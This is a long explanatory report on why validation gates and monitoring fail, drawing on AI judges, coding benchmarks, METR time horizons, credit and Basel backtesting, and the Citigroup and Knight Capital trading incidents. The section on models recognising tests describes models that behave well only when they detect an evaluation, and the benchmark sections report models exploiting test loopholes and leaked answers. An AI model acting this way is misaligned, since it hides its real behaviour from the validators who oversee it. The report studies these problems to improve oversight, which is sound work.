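Xu's second result is that the pipeline recorded checks that never ran as passes. The agent's test software skipped most runtime checks on any build it classified as unsafe to test. Across four runs with a total of 1,867 builds, the software skipped checks on 144 of 895 broken builds (16%) and one of 972 acceptable builds. Some builds may have appeared in more than one run, but the rate for broken builds was between 15.6% and 16.6% in every run.

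These skips limit what any runtime check can achieve. If s is the share of broken builds on which a check doesn't run, then:

detection rate in use = (1 − s) × detection rate when the check runs

When s is 0.16, a check doesn't run on 16% of broken builds. A check that detects half of the broken builds it runs on therefore detects 42% of all broken builds, and even one that never misses a fault when it runs would detect only 84%. Improving the check's logic can't raise this limit. The limit didn't apply to the script-error check, which ran on every build because it monitors the page load instead of testing the page afterwards.

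The pipeline's gate in effect failed open, so it ignored a strong warning sign. Of the 145 builds with skipped checks, 144 were broken, so holding them all for review would have delayed only one acceptable build. This might not add much to the script-error check, though. In the sample of 550, the software skipped checks on 39 broken builds and one acceptable one, and the narrower script-error check flagged the same number of each. They may well be the same builds, since a crash on loading would be an obvious reason not to test further.

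Common software tools can produce the same effect. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code, a project can require certain checks to pass before anyone merges a change. GitHub's *Status checks* warns that a skipped job reports "Success" and does not block a merge, even if the check is required. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* adds that if a job fails, any job that depends on it is skipped and may not block the merge either. If a project requires only the second job, a failed test in the first could therefore allow a change to be merged. But if a rule about which files have changed skips the whole workflow, its checks stay "Pending" and block the merge.

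CircleCI, which runs automated tests for software projects, had also planned to report skipped jobs as successes. According to its *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*, the company decided in 2025 not to report them, so that a required check has to run and pass before a merge. This makes the gate fail-closed, but it also holds up changes for which the check was never relevant. Xu suggests recording one of three results for each check: it flagged the item, it ran and found nothing, or it did not run.

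### A detector that missed every blank screen

A check may run without detecting the fault it is named for. The agent sometimes produced a blank screen, and two of its checks were supposed to catch this. Xu tested one of them on 239 screenshots that people had labelled as blank or acceptable. It flagged none of them, although 90 were blank, so its true detection rate is very unlikely to be above 3.3%. It had also missed all 14 builds in the main sample that someone had confirmed as blank.

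The detector samples a grid of points on the screen and reports a blank only if they all have nearly the same colour. A looser threshold would not fix it. Xu tested average brightness, a similar measure of the whole screen, and found that blank builds were usually darker than acceptable ones but that the two groups overlapped heavily. The best cut-off detected 84% of blank screens but also flagged 66% of acceptable ones. People could tell the two apart, so the developers would need a detector that measures something else.

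Anyone could have discovered this failure in minutes by giving the detector a few blank pages. The lender can test its income check in the same way, by submitting test applications with an extra zero in the income. Such a test shows only whether the check catches obvious faults, but it needs no labelled history and works even when real faults are too rare to measure. The test is worth repeating because a check can stop working as conditions change.

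Even a correct rejection is of little use if nobody can tell what caused it. In the AI judge's records for tens of thousands of builds, Xu found that 32.5% of rejections listed no issue. These rejections may have been correct, but a developer can't tell from the record what to fix, and an auditor can't tell whether the rejection was right.

### How accurate are AI judges?

Developers increasingly use language models as judges because the models can assess work that no fixed rule covers. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compares one such judge, serving as a gate, with human reviewers who read entire conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch, the gate caught two of the nine recurring problems the reviewers had identified. In another batch, of 100 conversations, it caught none of 23 defects. The pooled catch rate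 for the whole programme was about 18%, which Zhang and colleagues treat only as a rough indication because the batches counted different things.

The 18% describes only the gate, and the judge flagged much more. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described a fault in the shopping cart or the order confirmation step. But the judge could score only whether the agent understood the customer, used the brand's tone of voice and personalised its replies. It filed 113 of the 114 notes under tone of voice. The gate did not use these scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule, and it passed all 220. A more capable judge would not have changed the gate's results unless somebody had connected its scores to the gate.

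The conversations came from a program that generated many difficult orders, so the gate would probably do better with ordinary customers. When two people independently labelled 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, which suggests that a single reviewer also misses faults. If so, the gate's real detection rate could be even lower.

A low detection rate also distorts any quality figure from the gate. If a gate detects 20% of faulty conversations, raises no false alarms and fails 10% of all conversations, then half of all conversations are faulty. If it fails none, as happened here, the company cannot calculate the true rate by correcting the gate's figure and has to find it by other means.

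Some judges catch bad results but also reject many good ones. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) tested a judge of programs that combine two programmers' conflicting changes to the same code, comparing its verdicts with human labels on 292 results before relying on it. The judge accepted none of the bad results but only 64.6% of the good ones, so as a blocking gate it would have stopped more than a third of the good results. A version of the judge accepted two bad results in a separate sample of 20, so the judge may not catch every bad result elsewhere.

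Developers can reduce false alarms considerably if they measure them. MagicSchool, an American company that makes AI tools for schools, uses 21 AI judges to find faults in its products' answers. Staff then review the flagged answers without halting anything. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 24 of 4,002 flags (0.6%) on a set of test cases were correct. The team rewrote the judges' instructions to fail answers only for clear and serious faults, and chose the best model for each task. For most tasks, it also ran the same judge several times and flagged an answer only if every run failed it.

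A unanimity rule filters out false alarms because they often don't recur from run to run. If each run wrongly flags a sound answer 10% of the time, and the runs are independent, three runs will all flag it only 0.1% of the time. But if each run detects a real fault 90% of the time, the rule will miss that fault 27% of the time. Repeated runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so both effects are smaller in practice.

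After the changes, the judges raised 88 flags on the same cases, and 43 of them (49%) were right. To check that the judges had not simply become lenient, the team also gave them 570 answers with severe faults planted in them, and the judges caught them all. The evidence is weaker for milder faults, which the planted set did not include. Rohlfs and colleagues tuned the judges on the same cases they used to measure the improvement, so the judges may do less well on new ones.

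### Which rules need a judge?

A company can avoid some of these errors by using a judge only for checks that a fixed program can't do. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgment. Sending the dates to a judge wastes some money, but if the firm leaves materiality to a program, it will certify disclosures that nobody has assessed, and the record will look normal.

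Rhodes asked four language models to sort such conditions. They agreed almost perfectly on clear cases but much less on conditions from financial and AI regulation. No model was reliably cautious. GPT-4o misclassified 1% of the regulations' conditions that require judgment as checkable by a program, but it did so for 71% of those in the rules for a credit agent. The 71% figure is less certain because it covers only 24 conditions.

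Sorting the conditions more safely leaves less to automate. The credit agent has 73 conditions, and automating those that all four models classified as checkable would remove 56% of the calls to a judge but wrongly automate seven conditions. Rhodes also tried a stricter test, which generates a program for each condition and checks how it behaves, requiring, for example, that it read only data the agent can't alter. This test removed 27% of the calls and wrongly automated three conditions.

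In a preliminary run on artificial data, Rhodes automated about a third of the evaluations. The automation caused no missed violations, but over-flagging lowered accuracy by about five percentage points compared with sending everything to a judge. The lack of missed violations is weak evidence of safety because this run accepted a program if it agreed with a reference judge, and Rhodes later found that such agreement does not show whether a condition is suitable for a program to evaluate.

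### When people stop trusting the alarms

People who get many false alarms tend to respond less to later alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* summarises earlier experiments on this effect, usually called the "cry wolf phenomenon", in which frequent false alarms lowered operators' trust, slowed their reactions and made them less likely to respond at all. Programmers report something similar. More than two-thirds of the papers covered in *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2026), a review of research on programs that scan code for security holes, named false alarms as a recurring problem. Doctors who override medication alerts are another well-known case.

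The effect of false alarms on compliance varies. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites several driving-simulator studies in which false alarms reduced compliance, and others in which drivers complied about equally often at different false alarm rates. In the paper's second experiment, participants ignored both the fairly reliable warnings and the unreliable ones.

Giving less weight to such alarms can be reasonable. When 10% of builds are broken, a script-error alarm raises the chance that a build is broken to 38%. Holding the build is then worthwhile if releasing a broken build does more than 1.6 times as much harm as delaying an acceptable one. An engine-metadata alarm raises the chance only to 18%, so releasing a broken build would have to do more than about 4.4 times as much harm. A manager may therefore be right to override most engine-metadata alarms on minor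 products, but probably not on a product that could injure someone.

An organisation's override rate is poor evidence of negligence by itself. If a lender overrode 90% of its alarms, an investigator would need to check a sample of the loans involved to find out how many of the alarms had been right.

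## Why do validation criteria fall behind real conditions?

People write a gate's criteria using the evidence they have at the time, but applicants, markets and AI models keep changing. A lender's validators might require a new credit model to predict the default rate to within one percentage point on a fixed set of old applications. That rule may suit this year's applicants, but the gate can keep applying it correctly for years after a different kind of applicant has become common.

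### Outcomes arrive late

Suppose the lender counts a loan as a default if the borrower falls three months behind during the first 12 months. A validator who tests a new version in November 2026 knows the full outcome only of loans made in November 2025 or earlier. If she uses the most recent year of these loans, their average age is 18 months. If the version then stays in use for a year, the loans used to test it will be two and a half years old on average by the end.

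Testing more often helps only a little. *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (2026), a staff paper from the European Banking Authority, explains that EU law requires banks to regularly validate the models they use to rate borrowers. This includes backtesting, in which a validator compares a model's past forecasts with what happened. A bank can backtest every month, but a test of a 12-month forecast always covers loans from at least a year earlier.

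The validator could include younger loans, but she would then count some future defaults as good loans. If defaults occur evenly over the year, only half of them will have happened by six months, so a model that correctly predicts a 6% default rate will seem to be wrong by three percentage points. She could also use an earlier sign of trouble, such as a missed first payment. That result is available within weeks, but it does little to identify a borrower who will default after losing her job in the ninth month.

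### Applicants change, and so does their risk

Drift can make a criterion too weak without any change to the model or the test. Suppose self-employed drivers default at a rate of 12%, but the credit model predicts 7% for them and is right about everyone else. When drivers are 10% of applicants, the model's estimate for the whole group is only half a point too low, so the version passes the one-point rule. A delivery company then opens a depot nearby, and drivers become 40% of applicants. The same error now makes the overall estimate two points too low, but the version would still pass a test on the old applications.

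Drift can also affect how inputs relate to outcomes. If a rise in fuel prices pushed the drivers' default rate from 12% to 18%, the lender would still receive the same kinds of applications from the same kinds of people. It could detect the higher default rate only after the loans had had time to default, whereas it can see a change in the mix of applicants on the day they apply.

### Refused applicants leave no evidence

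A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose the current model refuses everyone whose estimated chance of default is above 10%, and a new version would accept some of them. The validator has no repayment records for these people, so she can test the new version only on applicants the current model accepted. If the current model is wrong about a group and refuses everyone in it, the lender can't discover the mistake from its own data.

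One remedy is to lend to a random sample of the people the model would refuse. Suppose the lender does this for 200 applicants and 30 default, at a loss of $6,000 each. It has lost $180,000 and waited a year to learn that the group's default rate is probably between 10% and 20%. That range is too wide to show whether these applicants were just above the limit or far above it.

A lender may similarly fail to notice that a decision gate has become far too strict. This could happen to the income check if, for example, more people began receiving their pay into accounts it can't read. Unless somebody looked into the stopped applications, the lender would know only that there were more of them.

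### How long can a bank's risk model be wrong?

A fault in a model can take a year to show even when its predictions can be checked every working day. A bank that trades securities, for example, uses a model to estimate a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, has banks compare this estimate with their trading results over 250 trading days, or about a year. A day with a larger loss is called an exception, and a bank with a correct model should have 2.5 exceptions on average.

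Under the Basel Committee's rules, five exceptions put the bank in an "amber zone" and raise the multiplier used to calculate its capital requirement from 1.50 to 1.70. The multiplier keeps rising with further exceptions, reaching 2.00 at ten. The bank can keep trading, but it needs more capital to do so.

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* sets out how often this test is wrong. If p is the chance of an exception on any one day, and the days are independent, the chance of at least k exceptions in 250 days is:

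P(X ≥ k) = 1 − Σ C(250, i) pⁱ(1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k − 1

C(250, i) is the number of ways to choose i days out of 250. For a correct model, p is 0.01, and the chances of zero, one, two, three and four exceptions are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. These add up to 89.2%, so a correct model has five or more exceptions in about 10.8% of years. If exceptions are twice as frequent as they should be, p is 0.02 and the chance of at most four is 43.9%, so the test flags the model in only about 56% of years.

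The Committee's figures also show what other thresholds would do:

| Exceptions needed for a flag | Flags a correct model | Flags a model with twice the exceptions | Flags a model with three times the exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45.7% | 87.8% | 98.1% |
| 4 | 24.2% | 73.8% | 94.3% |
| 5 | 10.8% | 56.1% | 87.2% |
| 6 | 4.1% | 38.4% | 76.3% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 23.6% | 62.5% |

Lowering the threshold from five to four would catch about 18 more of every 100 models with doubled exceptions, but would also flag about 13 more of every 100 correct ones. J, the share of faulty models flagged minus the share of correct models flagged, is slightly better at four (0.50) than at five (0.45). But if only one model in ten has the fault, 37% of flags are right with a threshold of five and 25% with a threshold of four. The Committee concluded that no single threshold keeps both kinds of error low, so it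 uses zones. In the amber zone, before taking action, the supervisor should encourage the bank to present more information about its model.

The same numbers can be used to calculate the delay. If a model suddenly gets worse and its exceptions double, the bank will have one every 50 trading days on average. The fifth exception after the change then arrives after an average of 250 trading days, although exceptions from before the change may trigger the flag sooner. Larger faults are flagged faster. If exceptions become five times as frequent, the average wait for the fifth is 100 trading days, and only about one such model in 200 gets through a full year without a flag.

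A longer test would separate good models from bad ones more reliably. Over 1,000 trading days, flagging any model with 15 or more exceptions would catch about 90% of models with twice the expected exception rate, while wrongly flagging about 8% of correct ones. But the test would take four years, and the calculation assumes that the model is equally accurate throughout. A validator who expects market conditions to change can't wait that long, because the oldest results will no longer reflect current conditions.

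Real error rates will differ from those in the table. Losses tend to cluster when markets are in turmoil, so the days are not independent. The Committee also has banks count exceptions twice, once with actual results and once with the results they would have had if their end-of-day positions had stayed the same. The larger count decides the zone, so a correct model can reach five exceptions on either count.

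### When the answers to a test leak

People who know a criterion can meet it without having the quality it is supposed to measure. If loan brokers learn that the income check adds up three months of deposits, they can tell applicants to move the same $2,000 back and forth between two accounts. The check then catches a smaller share of applicants whose income is too low, even though its code hasn't changed.

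AI models can adapt to a test through their training, even if nobody intends it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) linked the set to the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks from its models. At the time, the ability to complete software tasks was a key component of the framework's "Medium" risk level for model autonomy, so an error in the score could affect a safety decision.

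To make SWE-bench Verified a sound test, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems, then kept 500. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly because the hidden tests required a particular implementation or checked for functions that the description never mentioned.

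That is about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score at most 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the test had little room left to measure further improvement. The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it probably missed most hidden tests that accept bad solutions.

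The second problem was that models had seen the answers. OpenAI had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns on each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model, had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned a feature that the hidden tests required and roughly which later release of the software had introduced that feature.

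Flawed tests make a model look less capable than it is, while leaked answers make it look more capable, and the two errors don't cancel out predictably. Leaked answers are the greater danger when deciding whether a model is good enough to sell, but flawed tests are worse when deciding whether it is capable enough to need extra safeguards.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of coding problems. About five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that advice after an audit of the 731 public problems. A program flagged 286 of them as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30% of the whole set is broken. Meanwhile, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

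Together, the two results suggest that the high scores overstated the models' ability. The best model's score of 80.3% means it solved about 587 problems. Even by the lower count of broken problems, only 531 were sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken problems have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix passes. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the description left out. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

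OpenAI has a commercial interest in which tests its rivals use, but others have reached similar conclusions. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the older set "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. In *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one programmer who audited the whole newer set estimated that 15% to 24% of its problems are unsolvable. The programmer had reported the faults to the set's maintainers and received no reply.

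### When a model outgrows its test

A test with sound problems and secret answers still stops working once a model can solve nearly all of it. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, has documented this in its own work. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model is likely to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the group pays skilled people to attempt its tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

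P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

To find the time horizon h, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Suppose a model completes 80% of 16-hour tasks and the suite has nothing longer. The time horizon is 64 hours if β is 1, about 40 hours if β is 1.5, and about 116 hours if β is 0.7. METR would need results from longer tasks to tell which of these values is right.

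METR's measurements went through these stages within a few months. In January 2026, the group enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as already "nearly saturated". In April, Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) pointed out that METR's 12-hour estimate for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. On 8 May, METR added a notice to its results that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

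Small choices in the analysis also matter more near the limit. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the group's curve fitting. Correcting it lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected those of older models less.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from tests of public models on skills useful for AI research, and describes these skills as increasingly hard to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. The update came more than six months after the notice. Time horizons have doubled roughly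 every three to four months since 2024, and even at the slower rate, they nearly triple in six months.

If D is the doubling time and c is the longest horizon that a suite can measure, the suite lasts for:

time until saturation = D × log₂(c/h)

If models' time horizon starts at four hours and doubles every four months, a test suite that can measure up to 16 hours lasts eight months, and one that can measure up to 32 hours lasts 12. Doubling the length of the longest tasks adds only four months, while the people who attempt those tasks have to work twice as long on each. The trend may slow, but as long as it continues, each additional four months will require more work than the last.

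AI models could in principle help write new tests, but for now they seem more useful for finding faults in old ones. OpenAI used models to find faults in SWE-bench Pro and thinks such faults are now easier to detect. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, but its staff found none of the results useful.

Adding longer tasks would still leave a gap between the test and ordinary work because, as METR notes, its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. METR's curve for a model with a 12-hour horizon predicts success on well over half of three-hour tasks. The comparison is rough because the models, tasks and methods differ, but a lender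 or laboratory that relied only on the test suite would probably expect too much of a model. Success in OpenAI's data also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing one kind of software, and a single threshold would hide this variation.

### When a model recognises a test

A test also loses value if the model can tell it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

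A simple calculation shows how much this could distort a result. Let r be the share of tests that a model recognises. If it always behaves well when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use, then:

fault rate in testing = (1 − r) × fault rate in use

Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 2% of real tasks but avoids it whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, validators will see the action in 1% of them. If the next version recognises 90%, they will see it in 0.2%. The developer would report that faults had fallen by four-fifths, although users would encounter as many as before. Running more tests of the same kind would not correct the figure.

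It is unclear how much any particular model changes its behaviour when tested. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that test results often reveal little about behaviour in other settings. He also sees fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to serve a long-term goal. That would make deliberate deception over many tests less likely, but a model could still behave more carefully in a test because the test resembles those in its training.

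Validators can make tests look more like real work, for instance by using actual user requests. This helps only until models learn to detect the remaining differences. Evidence from real use is less prone to this problem, but it is available only after release.

### Why it takes so long to change a criterion

Even when everyone suspects that a criterion is out of date, somebody has to show that it is, and somebody else has to approve a new one. Suppose fuel prices rise in January 2026 and drivers begin to default more often. The full outcomes of the lender's January loans are known in January 2027. The validators want three months of such loans, so they wait until the end of March and then spend a month on analysis. If the committee that approves criteria meets every quarter, a new rule might take effect in July 2027. Even though nobody in the process was slow, the old rule will have governed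 releases for 18 months after conditions changed.

Outside testers of AI models often have too little time to run even their existing tests. METR needs at least one to two weeks to run its existing test suite on a model. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio, which tests what models know about biology, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model and narrowed its assessment. Under a voluntary standard for such work, at least 20 business days are often necessary. In four days, a validator can report that a test no longer suits the model but can hardly build and check a better one.

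Rules change even more slowly. The European Union's AI Act treats programs that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so in Europe the lender's credit model would fall under its requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, delayed them until 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, the new date is 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported the change in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

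The postponement was largely due to a lack of criteria. The Act states its requirements in general terms, and two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to turn them into technical standards that companies can test against. The two bodies missed their 2025 deadline and in October 2025 adopted faster procedures, aiming to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The European Commission cited the missing standards when it proposed the postponement in November 2025.

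The postponement spares companies from having to prove they meet unfinished standards. It also lets European lenders use credit models for another 16 months without meeting the Act's high-risk duties, although banking and data protection law still apply. By then, the standards will reflect what their drafters knew about AI systems a year or more earlier. American bank supervisors took 15 years to replace their 2011 guidance on models, and the new text excludes generative AI.

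### The case for leaving criteria alone

Changing a criterion makes it harder to compare results over time. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of how long time horizons had taken to double since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied yearly growth from about tenfold to about seventeenfold. METR attributes the changes in its estimates mainly to the new tasks and to random variation. Someone who compared an old model's score on the old suite with a new model's score on the new one could mistake the effect of changing the test for progress. METR reduced this problem by retesting earlier models on the new tasks, but a company can do that only if it has kept its old models.

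Fixed criteria also stop developers from changing the test after a model fails it. Suppose a new version of the credit model scores 78 and the minimum is 80. The lending department can almost always find some way in which the test set no longer resembles current applicants, and it may well be right. But it would have had no reason to look if the version had scored 82. If the department can change the test whenever it dislikes a result, the gate will eventually pass every version.

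Noise is another reason for caution, because the Basel test flags a correct model in about one year out of nine. A bank that rebuilt its model after every such flag would often replace a good model with an untested one. The Basel Committee has kept the test's basic design since its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), so supervisors have been able to apply much the same standard to banks for three decades.

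These arguments are strong against changing a criterion after an unwelcome result, but much weaker against ever changing it. If the answers to a fixed test have leaked, its scores are still comparable but no longer measure skill. OpenAI's two audits are a better model for retiring a test, because the company published its methods and counts, and other people could find similar faults themselves. The lender could add two safeguards. Someone other than the developer would decide on the change before seeing the new version's score, and the validators would run the old and new tests side by side for a time.

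Continuous monitoring can also offset some of a fixed gate's weaknesses. The lender could keep its release test unchanged for a year and check every month whether the mix of applicants still resembles the test set. If the share of self-employed drivers rose above 20%, validators would have to retest the model on a sample with more of them. In the earlier example, the model's overall error reaches one point at exactly that share, so the rule would catch the problem before the error exceeded the limit. The monthly check needs no repayment records, so it would reveal the problem months before the first extra defaults.

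Monitoring helps much less when fuel prices rise but the mix of applicants stays the same, because the lender still has to wait for borrowers to miss payments. It also produces false alarms. If the lender monitors ten inputs every month, and each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%. Staff who had investigated several of these might reasonably give the next one less attention. The Basel rules partly address this by attaching a consequence to the number of exceptions, with the multiplier rising to 1.70 at five. Without a similar rule, such as an automatic new test at 20%, the lender's managers could read about the drivers in every monthly report and leave the model unchanged.

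## What happens when a check can warn but not stop?

An advisory gate prevents harm only if somebody reads its warning, understands it and can stop the pipeline in time. Official investigations of three financial firms and one government department describe failures at different steps. In each case a check detected signs of trouble, but the pipeline kept running for between 14 minutes and about three years.

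### Citigroup: 711 warnings and one button

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the order-entry program's field for the number of units of a share index, instead of the field for the value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the program built a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

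Two British regulators later fined the firm. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstructs the morning in detail. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, also covers the preceding four years. Orders normally went from the entry program to a trading system called CitiSmart, where an algorithm split each one into small pieces and sold them over the day.

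A field on the entry screen multiplies the number of units by the index price, so it should have revealed the mistake. But the price feed was down that morning and the program used −1 as the price, so the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and continued. Other fields on the screen showed the true total, but the trader did not look at them. Missing data had produced a reassuring result, as it did when the AI agent's test software recorded skipped checks as passes.

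At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings. It showed 18 lines at a time, so the full list filled 40 screens, and the trader did not have to scroll through it. The Prudential Regulation Authority counts 65 of the warnings as hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The other 646 were soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss all at once with a button marked "Override soft warnings". The only other choice was "Cancel all". The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading to the end of the list. At the bottom was a soft warning about the value of the whole basket, which was far above a $100 million limit. Because of the missing prices, the warning showed only that the program could not find the total.

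The hard blocks applied to any single stock order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. They stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion, or 56% of the basket, while the soft blocks stopped nothing. The FCA gives these figures for what happened to the 349 orders:

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the entry program stopped them | 58 | $248bn |
| CitiSmart did not accept them | 7 | $7bn |
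| CitiSmart began to sell them, then suspended them | 242 | $163bn |
| Nothing suspended them | 42 | $24.6bn |

The trader then had to give final confirmation in a second, much simpler pop-up, which showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion. This was more than 3,000 times the intended sale, but the trader clicked "OK", so the length of the list probably doesn't fully explain why the warnings failed. Habit may be part of the explanation. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk had closed a pop-up that pointed to a real fault, and indicated afterwards that traders often received it because of problems with market data and price limits.

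Other people received warnings too. Within six seconds CitiSmart produced 284 alerts, one for each order it had accepted, because every order exceeded $25 million. These alerts could not stop an order. The team that normally watched them had gone on scheduled leave at 08:48 and handed over to a desk that mostly monitored orders from outside clients. That desk phoned other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why the market was falling, but it did not escalate the alerts. A second monitoring team had a filter that removed 226 of 234 suspension alerts. This team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, received no reply, and followed up four hours later.

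By then the trader had found the mistake. At 09:07 a separate risk screen showed a large and growing short position where the trader expected a long one, and at 09:10:30, after several attempts, the trader cancelled the basket. A broad index of European shares had fallen by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million, and the two fines came to about £61.6 million.

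The hard and soft blocks acted on the same mistake by the same trader, so the difference between them can't be due to different staff or market conditions. However, the hard blocks stopped only what their criteria covered. The orders that got past them averaged about $670 million, well below the $2 billion limit for a single stock. The London desk had no hard limit on the value of a whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, and the FCA concludes that it would have cancelled every order. The London firm added the same limit 11 days after the incident, having already cut its single-stock limit to $250 million.

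The algorithm's slowness also protected the firm. CitiSmart accepted orders worth $189 billion but sold less than 1% of that in 14 minutes, because it was spreading the sales over the day. With a faster method, the trader would have done far more damage before noticing.

The firm's internal auditors had reported the weakness in August 2020. While reviewing other desks, they found that nobody in its European business monitored whether traders' overrides of soft blocks in this program were appropriate, and they warned that wrong orders might disrupt the market. The Prudential Regulation Authority had also criticised the firm's trading controls repeatedly since 2018. These findings could not stop trading either. The regulator accepts that the firm fixed a significant majority of the issues its auditors and compliance staff raised during the period, but the limit that would have stopped this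 basket was still missing.

### Knight Capital: 97 emails before the market opened

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router filled each customer's order by sending smaller orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how this router lost the firm more than $460 million on 1 August 2012.

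The fault had several parts:

- Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code in place.
- In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and did not retest the function.
- In July 2012 it installed new code that reused the old on-switch for Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no second person check the installation.

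Any order that reached the eighth server with the switch on therefore started a function that could not tell when to stop.

Customer orders for pre-market trading triggered the first warnings. Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and the staff generally did not review them. The emails had no effect on the router, and Knight had not given anyone the job of acting on them.

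After the market opened, the eighth server processed 212 customer orders and kept sending orders for each one. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades, roughly 19,000 per customer order. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its losses averaged about $10 million a minute.

Senior staff did see the second warning. At the opening, their monitoring program showed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the program sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limit, so the person watching had to know it. The program also fell behind in heavy trading, and Knight had not connected it to the router. By the end, the unwanted positions were more than 3,000 times the limit.

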